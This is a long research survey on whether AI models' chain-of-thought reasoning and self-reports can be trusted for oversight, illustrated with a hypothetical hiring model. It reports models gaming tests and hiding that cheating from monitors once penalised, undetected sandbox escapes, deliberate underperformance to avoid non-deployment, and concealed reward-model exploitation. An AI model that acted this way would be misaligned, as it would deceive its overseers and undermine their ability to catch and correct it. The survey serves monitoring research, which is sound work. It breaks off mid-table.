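OpenAI researchers began by only monitoring for cheating. While they were training what was then the company's most advanced model, it discovered two ways to pass coding tests without solving the task, and both spread to nearly every training environment. The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for these cases. It caught 60% of them when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. False alarms were about equally common, since roughly 81% of its flags were correct in the first setup and 77% in the second. The gain therefore came from the reasoning, in which the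 model often wrote down its plan.

For the penalty experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model on coding tasks where it could cheat by editing the tests, although its instructions told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed after they undid the model's edits. With an ordinary reward for passing, cheating rose steadily during training. A monitor that read only the reasoning eventually caught almost all the cheating, because the model wrote about it openly.

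Then they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. In simplified form,

$$R = T(y) - Q(c),$$

where $Q$ is a penalty for reasoning in which the monitor sees an intention to cheat. At first this worked. The model became more capable, and Baker and colleagues also describe it as better aligned at this stage. With more training, it went on cheating at a significant rate while its reasoning looked harmless, and the monitor no longer saw the problem.

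A made-up example illustrates why the effect might reverse. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time, cheating always succeeds, and $Q$ is 0.9. Honest work then earns 0.2 on average, cheating with a written plan earns 0.1, and cheating without one earns 1. A model that nearly always writes down its plans will mostly learn from the first two rewards, which favour honesty. But occasionally it will, by chance, cheat without writing down a plan, and each time it does, training makes that behaviour more likely. The monitor's count of flagged cases falls both while the model is becoming more honest and later, when it is learning to cheat without a written plan, so the count can't distinguish the two phases.

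Google has since reported something similar in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose figures Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analyzed a small existing training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. Over the run, features of solutions associated with cheating rose by 26%, while vocabulary related to cheating fell by 61%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

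If the number of cheats rose by the same 26%, every 1,000 cheats at the start became 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned cheats would have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned cheats fell from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted only the mentioned cheats would have reported a 10% decline.

Small amounts of such pressure may do little harm. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some released models. According to CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, which reposts the announcement, the company found no clear evidence that this had made the models harder to monitor. That is compatible with Baker's experiment, where the problem appeared only after a lot of optimization.

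Monitoring can put indirect pressure on reasoning even if no one penalizes the reasoning itself. Baker's team repaired training environments when the monitor caught a model exploiting them. Cheats that the monitor missed still earned reward, so the repairs could in theory select for undetected cheats. The researchers had found no sign of this, but said they didn't know how much pressure was safe.

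The paper also lists reasons why developers might put pressure on reasoning anyway. Shorter reasoning is cheaper. If a company shows the reasoning to users, the text has to comply with its usage policies, which is a reason to train it to look acceptable. The paper suggests showing users a summary from a separate model and leaving the original text alone. It uses the term "monitorability tax" for any performance or money that developers give up to keep reasoning informative. A vendor of hiring software could easily face the same choice, since few employers would want to show a rejected applicant reasoning that discusses race.

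### When the text can still describe the computation

Not every reward on the reasoning has this effect, and studies of reinforcement learning had disagreed about whether it makes reasoning less informative. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the outcome before training in 2026. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the reasoning text:

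$$R = R_{\text{output}}(y) + R_{\text{text}}(c).$$

The reward for the output shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever leads to a good answer, while the reward for the reasoning text shapes the words. The model can score well on both and still describe its computation truthfully only if words that score well can accurately describe a computation that scores well.

A reward on the reasoning conflicts with a reward on the output if no reasoning text can score well on the first while honestly describing the computation that earns the second. Baker's penalty is an example, since cheating passed the tests and an honest description of cheating lost points. The rewards are orthogonal if at least one text can do both. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, because a model can announce a plan to cheat just as clearly in capitals. The rewards are aligned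 if text that scores well also makes the model compute in a way that improves its output, as should happen with a reward for sound steps in a mathematical derivation. This framework predicts that monitorability falls when the rewards conflict, stays the same when they are orthogonal, and improves when they are aligned.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in two settings, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt. In one setting, the model had to follow a series of coin flips and give the final state, while the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model had to plant a backdoor (a hidden weakness) in code, while the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. As predicted, monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones.

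One of the conflicting rewards in the coin task was a length penalty. It pushed the model into abbreviations that no longer showed unambiguously what it was reasoning about. To see how this could happen, suppose a coin starts heads up, and someone turns it over, leaves it, and turns it over twice more. The full record is "heads, tails, tails, heads, tails". If the model has room for only one letter per step, a reader who finds a "t" can't tell whether it means "tails" or "turned". (Researchers can sometimes train a model to write out compressed reasoning again.)

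A length penalty can be orthogonal to getting the answer right or conflict with it, depending on the problem and the budget. Suppose the plain record takes two tokens per step and the budget is 100. A sequence of 20 steps needs 40 tokens, so the penalty is orthogonal. A sequence of 200 steps needs 400, so the penalty conflicts with getting the answer right. A limit on average length is harder to classify in advance because the model distributes the tokens among the problems.

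The framework assumes that the reasoning is transparent before training starts and that the model needs the written steps to get the answer. It also treats pressure on the output as pressure on the computation alone, but Drori and colleagues found that a penalty on answers can also change the reasoning text, through feedback spillover.

### A quota that the model may or may not mention

The hiring model described earlier must accept applicants from two groups at equal rates. Its output reward depends on choosing good applicants and meeting that target. In this hypothetical example, using separate cut-offs for the two groups earns an average of 0.9 per decision. A lottery also meets the target but picks weaker applicants, so it earns 0.5. In one version of the training, a grader subtracts 0.3 whenever the reasoning mentions an applicant's group. The other version has no such penalty.

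| What the model does | What its reasoning describes | Reward if mentions cost 0.3 | Reward if mentions are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | The cut-offs | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Separate cut-offs | Only the applicant's qualifications | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lottery | The lottery | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the objective penalizes mentions, the rewards are in conflict, because the model can earn 0.9 only by using the cut-offs without writing about them. If the developer didn't care about applicant quality, the rewards would be orthogonal, because a lottery would earn as much as the cut-offs and the model could describe the lottery truthfully without naming a group. Whether a ban on mentions produces an unreported adjustment thus depends on what else the objective rewards.

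When training doesn't penalize mentions, both ways of writing about the cut-offs earn the same reward, so the framework predicts that training will leave the model's habits unchanged. But the framework assumes that the model is transparent to begin with, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested already left race and sex out of their reasons. Training without a penalty wouldn't push such a model to start mentioning them. Screening a résumé also takes little written reasoning, so it doesn't fit the framework's other assumption well. These predictions come from experiments on coins and code, and nobody seems to have tested them on hiring.

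### How well models control their own reasoning

Kaufmann and colleagues consistently found conflicting rewards much harder to optimize than the other kinds. They attribute this to models' strong tendency to reason transparently, which takes a lot of pressure to overcome. They suggest that this tendency explains why some earlier experiments rewarded obfuscation but didn't produce it.

Evidence from outside training supported the same conclusion in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports tests of controllability, a model's ability to change its reasoning text in ways that could make monitoring harder. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning to each, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words relevant to the problem. They then counted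 how often the models followed these instructions in their reasoning.

None of the 13 models followed the instruction more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest rate was 0.1%. The models generally understood the instruction, and many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but compliance fell as models reasoned for longer. In one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, it fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. Prompts found by an automated search raised it too, but the improvement mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

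Low controllability is good evidence that those models couldn't easily disguise their reasoning on request, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of training with a penalty. The model in Baker's experiment didn't need to follow an instruction to leave something out, since the reward had made reasoning with such omissions more common over many updates. OpenAI also concedes that direct pressure on the chain of thought could still make monitoring fail.

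Reinforcement learning can even make a model's reasoning more informative without anyone rewarding that. Earlier work had found that this sometimes happens in the early stages of training on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied this training across several model families and subjects, and found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity. A developer therefore can't count on it for a narrow task like screening applicants.

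### The decline in monitorability during 2026

The March result on controllability was out of date within six months. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about that reasoning 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so much less often: GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Astra also used fewer tokens overall. When it knew of a monitor and was attempting something harmful, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately, although no length limit required this, and occasionally got past monitors that read only the reasoning.

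OpenAI also tested whether Astra could solve extra mathematics problems on the side without alerting a monitor. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions, and knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, caught it every time. OpenAI inferred that the risk may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. The commentary disputes this, because written reasoning can still help a model misbehave if the model writes out only the innocent parts of the task. For example, a hiring model could accurately compare applicants' work experience in its reasoning and omit that it moved the cut-off because of an applicant's group.

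The causes of the drop are disputed. OpenAI attributed it to greater intelligence and denied that direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in the network's architecture were responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the drop was larger than the earlier trend predicted. It also notes that OpenAI's March study found that control fell with reinforcement learning, and that Astra makes some use of recurrent depth. In this design, the network passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it compute more before it writes the next token. OpenAI considers the design's effect on Astra minimal.

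OpenAI later studied these causes across several stages of training in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). It used two indirect measures, controllability and how much a model can do without any chain of thought. Models did more without written reasoning if their pretrained versions had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

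The finding about reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March result, where control fell tenfold. The March figure came from one small model trained on mathematics, so the effect may depend on what the training contains. Perplexity is a harder problem, because lowering it is the purpose of pretraining. If lower perplexity does make reasoning harder to monitor, monitorability would keep declining even if every developer stopped putting pressure on the reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for this link and asks all the leading developers to publish how perplexity and monitorability are related in their own models. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had already conceded in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

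On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its tests of models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. In September, AISI had warned that its first estimate for Astra might be too high because some of the problems could have been in the model's training data. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still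 struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Another test examined monitors that see only a model's actions. Researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the most weakly protected setup, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

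According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A slightly lower cut-off for one group of applicants is easy to disguise, because each decision looks ordinary. It also takes little reasoning, and a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing out its reasoning hardly needs to do so to adjust a score. Tests on matched applications are likely to remain more informative about such adjustments than the model's reasoning.

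Outsiders also depend on developers for most of these measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to the reasoning and publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much more they detect when they can read the reasoning. In its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four. Because these indicators measure the finished model, readers would still need a description of the training rewards to learn that a model had trained under a length quota, or that a grader had marked down certain words in its reasoning.

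## Asking models to describe tendencies they were trained into

A model that leaves a factor out of its reasoning may still be able to name it when asked. To check the answer, researchers have to know what drives the model's decisions, so in the main experiments they train a tendency into the model themselves. These experiments taught tendencies through examples of single choices, and none trained a model to produce a target share of outputs. They therefore give direct evidence about whether models can describe what training did to them, but only indirect evidence about quotas.

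### Models trained to take risks

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, which means they trained them further on a small set of examples. The risk experiment used 288 multiple-choice questions, according to *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, which describes a replication. One question offers a choice between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The examples, which never described the model, taught some models to pick the risky option and others the safe one, always by answering with a single letter.

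The researchers then asked the models about themselves, with no examples in the prompt. Asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking". The models trained on safe choices serve as a control because they saw the same questions in the same format. Any difference in how the two groups describe themselves must therefore come from the choices they learned. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code and to play a game in which the model gets a user to say a certain word.

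Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models. They counted 100% of the answers about risk as accurate self-descriptions, 85% of those about insecure code, and 66% of those about the game with one word and 56% with another. Adding one fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state, without fine-tuning, produced almost the same scores. The vectors for risk and code worked only on their own subject, and scores with the wrong vector were between 10% and 22%.

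The Gemma 3 replication also found that training had in effect added a single vector. The vector for safe choices pointed toward words such as "cautious" and away from words such as "thrilling". Removing the word "you" from the questions changed the answers little. A vector that pushes every answer toward caution would make a model both choose safe options and call itself safe, without the model examining its own choices.

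The same replication failed on a harder question, whether models can report that their behavior depends on a trigger. Betley and colleagues had trained some models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that these models could, to some extent, report having one. In Gemma 3, the original model claimed to have a trigger just as often as the models that had one. This may matter for quotas, because an adjustment that affects only borderline applicants also depends on a condition.

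### Stating the weights behind a decision

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They invented 100 tasks in which a model chooses on behalf of a character, for example a condo for Macbeth. The options in each task differ in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each attribute $i$ the researchers drew a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character prefers the option $o$ with the higher score

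$$U(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to a common range. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.

A model may not learn exactly the weights that generated its examples, so the researchers estimated the weights it actually used. They had it make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression,

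$$P(\text{choose } a \text{ over } b)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \hat w_i\,(a_i-b_i)\Big),$$

where σ turns a score into a probability. In separate conversations, they showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it announce a choice. They averaged ten such answers per character. This gave 500 pairs of stated and actual weights, and the table shows how strongly the two correlate:

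| What the models were asked to describe | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, asked of the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, asked of the fine-tuned models | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights for new characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights for new characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row controls for guessing. Common sense doesn't reveal whether Macbeth would want low ceilings or high ones, and the original models' answers were nearly unrelated to the trained-in weights. To give the models practice at reporting, the researchers fine-tuned them on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

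These correlations still allow large errors. If the actual weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, answering zero every time gives a typical error of 58 points. A correlation of 0.54 reduces that to 49 at best, and one of 0.75 to 38. Errors that large could easily hide a small preference for one group of applicants. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported exactly half of every weight would still score 1.

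The last two rows show that practice carried over to decisions for characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the model. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense can influence both how a model chooses a cereal and how it describes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues also didn't test whether practice helps with anything besides weighing attributes.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment on Qwen3 models of five sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its weights accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative correlations, which the researchers can't explain. In a tuned run of the largest model, good reports came much later than good choices:

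| Training step | Actual weights against trained-in weights | Stated weights against actual weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

If a developer had stopped training as soon as the model's choices were good enough, the model would have followed its weights but been unable to state them.

### Telling self-knowledge from a good guess

A model's accurate report about itself may rest on information that is also available from outside. The usual control is to put the same question to a predictor that has the same outside information but no access to the model's inner workings. If the predictor does equally well, the model's report gives no evidence of such access. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same data. Other apparent successes have failed this kind of test. *In-Context Neurofeedback*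 (2026) describes an experiment in which models estimated their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. They judged this from the style of the text they had written, and a different model that read the same text did just as well.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, regard Plunkett and colleagues' study as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They accept that the models weren't guessing from the prompt, but point out that fine-tuning might have stored a fact about Macbeth's tastes that the model later looks up. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes the general problem that training can install a tendency and a matching description separately, so the description would survive if the tendency went away. Betley and colleagues had raised the same possibility, that behaviour and report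 are "two different effects of the same training data".

A stored description is useful to an auditor while it is true, but later training can make it out of date. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers, which made them harmful in many other ways, and then retrained them on correct answers. After the first training, average harmfulness rose to 0.71 and the models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62, both on scales from 0 to 1. After retraining, harmfulness fell to 0.43 and the self-ratings fell to 0.14. Across all 15 models in the study, including some trained on insecure code, self-ratings and behaviour correlated strongly, at 0.79. But the two smaller trivia models rated themselves much less harmful after retraining, although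 their behaviour had only partly recovered.

Atkinson and colleagues examined whether their models' choices and reports draw on the same weights. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to each, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the same weights as the choices. The two groups' scores overlap, however, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong.

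The strongest evidence that models guess at their own tendencies comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured 12 models on nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving in to a user's pushback, and asked each model to predict how often it, and "capable AI agents in general", would behave that way in different situations. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but it was 0.28 for their predictions about AI agents in general and 0.35 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. Recent large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

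One of the nine tests, DiscrimEval, measures how decisions shift with a person's demographic group. Models differ a lot on it, so each had distinctive behaviour to predict. When the models had only a description, the correlation was −0.11 for questions about the model itself and 0.15 for questions about AI in general. With the exact test questions, both were 0.26. Self-predictions on this test did add a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, asking about "you" instead of AI in general lowered the predicted rate by 15 percentage points when the models had only a description.

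These findings are compatible with Plunkett and colleagues' results because the two studies asked about different kinds of tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about habits that models had picked up in ordinary training, while Plunkett and colleagues trained in arbitrary preferences and asked about them in almost the same form as the training examples. Like Plunkett and colleagues, a developer who trains a model to a quota instills something new, but the developer's examples may never tie it to a named character and five listed attributes.

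### One decision or a general tendency

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that rates may be especially hard for a model to report because no single run of the network computes them. Training can connect a description to an individual answer, which the network computes in one run, but a rate across many situations exists only in the weights as a whole.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to answer questions about single cases, such as whether an answer would change without a certain hint. The correct explanations came from an earlier version of the model, whose behaviour then drifted during training. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 79% of cases with hints, 82% of moral judgments about users' stories and 63% of refusals. This happened only when a KL penalty kept the behaviour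 from drifting too far. (Rewards can also improve reports of this kind.)

Suppose a hiring model judges 100 applicants, each from group A or group B, and we know what it would have decided if each had belonged to the other group. For 95 applicants, the decision would be the same. The other five would get an interview as members of group A but not as members of group B.

A reviewer can ask after each decision, "Would you have decided differently if this applicant were from the other group?" The true answer is "no" for 95 of the 100 decisions and "yes" for the other five, so a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate and never reveals the adjustment. If the reviewer asks about only ten randomly chosen decisions, there is a 58% chance that they include none of the five, in which case even a perfectly accurate model will answer "no" every time.

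The preference could also be spread evenly. Suppose every applicant has a 55% chance of an interview as a member of group A and a 50% chance as a member of group B. "Probably not" is then an accurate answer in all 100 cases, even though the model favours group A by five percentage points.

The reviewer can instead ask, "Out of 100 applicants, how many more would you accept if all of them were from group A instead of group B?" The correct answer is five. "I judge everyone on merit" might pass as a description of most single decisions, but it is wrong about the tendency. A correct answer isn't proof of self-knowledge either, since a model that has read about audits of hiring software might guess a small gap in group A's favour. To find out, researchers could train three copies of the model with different preferences and ask each the same question:

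| Copy trained to favour | Actual gap in points | Answer from self-knowledge | Guess based on audits | Blanket denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Neither group | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Group B | −5 | −5 | +5 | 0 |

The guess and the denial are each right for one copy, so researchers who tested only one model could mistake either answer for self-knowledge. They would also have to measure the actual gap on far more than 100 applicants, because if only five decisions depend on the group, all five will go the same way by chance one time in 16.

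Models seldom volunteer the tendencies that researchers have trained into them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters described such behaviours less than 10% of the time when asked general questions about themselves. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. On behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data, it raised the rate to 38% for the smallest model and 77% for the largest.

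They also tried an adapter on a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model and to hide this aim. The model reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter, including one that training had not directly instilled, and only 2 without it. It never stated the aim behind them. Similarly, a hiring model might report that it gives extra points for a certain school without mentioning that the points help to equalise acceptance rates. The reports can also be false. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) found that where these adapters missed a hidden behaviour, they consistently led the model to report a wrong one.

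## Rewarding models for reporting what moved their answers

Models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable without training, so several teams have tried to train models to report accurately. Five methods differ in what earns the reward and in who or what checks the report. A sixth, more general proposal is to score a set of answers together. Tests of the five methods used planted hints, coding tasks that allowed cheating, and instructions that the model could break. The results are direct evidence about reports on single answers, and apply to quota-like targets only by analogy.

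### Admitting hints before training rewards them

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to admit when hints influenced its answers, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for following them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't say so, Claude 4 Sonnet lightly edited the reasoning from the version without the hint so that it gave the wrong answer and named the hint as the cause. When the hint made no difference, the reasoning from the version without it was kept. The researchers then trained Llama to imitate about 3,350 examples, which covered two kinds of hint.

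In the reinforcement learning that followed, 90% of the questions contained a hint, and only the wrong answer it pointed to earned a reward. Five of the seven kinds of hint were new to the model. It learned to follow them almost every time, as did two comparison models, one with no preparation and one trained to ignore hints. The prepared model followed a new kind of hint without admitting it in 6% of its answers, compared with 88% and 99% for the other two.

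The rate of admissions rose from 43% to 94% in this last stage, even though nothing in it rewarded them. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning comes before a rewarded answer, so a model that already writes about hints can learn to do so more often.

The main objection is that the model ended up saying that hints had influenced almost all its answers. Turpin and colleagues averaged how often it admitted a hint's influence when there was one and how often it made no such claim when there was none. Guessing would score 50%. The model reached 77% during training and then fell to 57%. Its admissions were nearly always true in this experiment, because the hints did determine almost every answer. But a hiring model that cites group membership in every decision is as uninformative as one that never does. The admissions also became vaguer, and most no longer indicated what the model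 would have answered without the hint.

### A separate report after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) announced a method that doesn't target the model's reasoning. After GPT-5 completes a task, another message asks it to report what a good answer should have achieved, whether its answer achieved each item, and any doubts or judgement calls. Another language model scores the report for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep its first reward and earn a second one by admitting it. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used this process in a quarter of the training and kept its examples separate from those used to train the tasks.

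A model could try to fool the second judge too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honest reports will usually earn more reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding problem would succeed 10% of the time, while a trick would fool the grader 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. If a false report would also fool its judge half the time, an honest report earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

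One test of the argument used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, such as 12 and 18 words in turn, and it learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more of these violations in the answers. The same judge also scored the model's reports, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

On most other tests, training also made the reports more likely to admit bad behaviour. An exception was a test in which the model deliberately answered badly because a high score would have stopped its deployment. In that test, the reports often admitted the wrong answers but left out the motive. On tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, Barak and colleagues found that a monitor that read the reports often did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

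This is a serious limitation for hiring, where outsiders want to know how much a factor influenced the decision. Barak and colleagues concede that a model might confess honestly to the questions developers ask, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". They also found that confused models failed to confess more often than models that had misbehaved on purpose. A cut-off that a network learned without anyone planning it may be closer to confusion.

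### Reasoning that lets a reader predict other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, check a model's reasoning against its behaviour. They write two versions of a question, for instance with and without a hint, and run the model on both. A second model, the simulator, reads the first version with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the other version. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to admit the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that misled the simulator less likely, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds. Falsely claiming that a hint had influence also misleads the simulator, so the method discourages the model from admitting influence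 indiscriminately.

The method doesn't discourage models from being influenced. In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and says she thinks she wasn't. After training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b argues that she was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

Hase and Potts scored the monitoring by multiplying the share of true cases caught by the share of other cases correctly passed, then taking the square root. Yan and Hewitt used the same product without the square root. On logic questions, a monitor caught 12% of gpt-oss-120b's influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, the score rose by 31 to 48 points. Reaching a score of 78% took two hours with rewriting and more than ten with reinforcement learning alone. In Hase and Potts's own comparison,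 their method raised the score by 27 points and Turpin's raised it by 5.

The method worked much less well beyond planted hints. When a language model wrote more varied changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of four datasets it rose because the answers had become more predictable, without any help from the reasoning. Training on hints didn't carry over to these varied changes either. The method also helped less with hints against an answer, such as a code comment that marked an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score on these rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer. If the same holds in hiring, a model might learn to disclose that group membership helped one applicant but not that it counted against another.

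### Tying the answer to the reasoning

A model can write a sensible argument and still take its answer straight from the prompt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to close this route without grading the reasoning at all. The model answers and earns rewards as usual, and only the update of its weights changes. They tested four versions:

- Block the answer from drawing on the prompt while the program calculates the update.
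- Leave that calculation alone, but block the learning signal that runs from the answer directly to the prompt.
- Let only the reasoning text contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- Distort the model's internal representation of the prompt in a way that makes its task harder, and train it to cope.

In the main test, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. Under every method, it learned to cheat by copying the expected results into a table. It passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the model's reasoning after ordinary training or under the second version of the update. It appeared much more often under the other three versions, most reliably under the third. A 12-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

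The third version also helped with hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary mathematics and tested it with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a normally trained model, but in about 90% of the cases where it did, the hint appeared in its reasoning. With ordinary training, such mentions became rarer over time.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcuts became more visible but didn't go away. Hiring poses a further difficulty because information can pass through the reasoning without any explanation of its role. If a chain of thought begins by repeating an applicant's name, the model can infer the applicant's likely race or sex from it and use that in the decision. The answer would then depend on the written text, even though a reader would see only a name.

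Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do reward the reasoning, but without a judge. For a prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward measures how much likelier the model finds an output after its own reasoning than after the average chain in the group:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right],$$

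where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the one-token output "accept" has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 after three others. The average is 0.6 and the reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If all four chains led to the same probability, the reward would be zero.

Training treats the best quarter of chains as equally good, so it concentrates on the least informative ones. A second term penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, so that it can't easily raise its reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

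Anwar and colleagues tried this on models whose reasoning earlier training had damaged. One had learned to cheat on coding tests and evade a monitor. Another had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers and to keep this out of its reasoning:

| Damaged model | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
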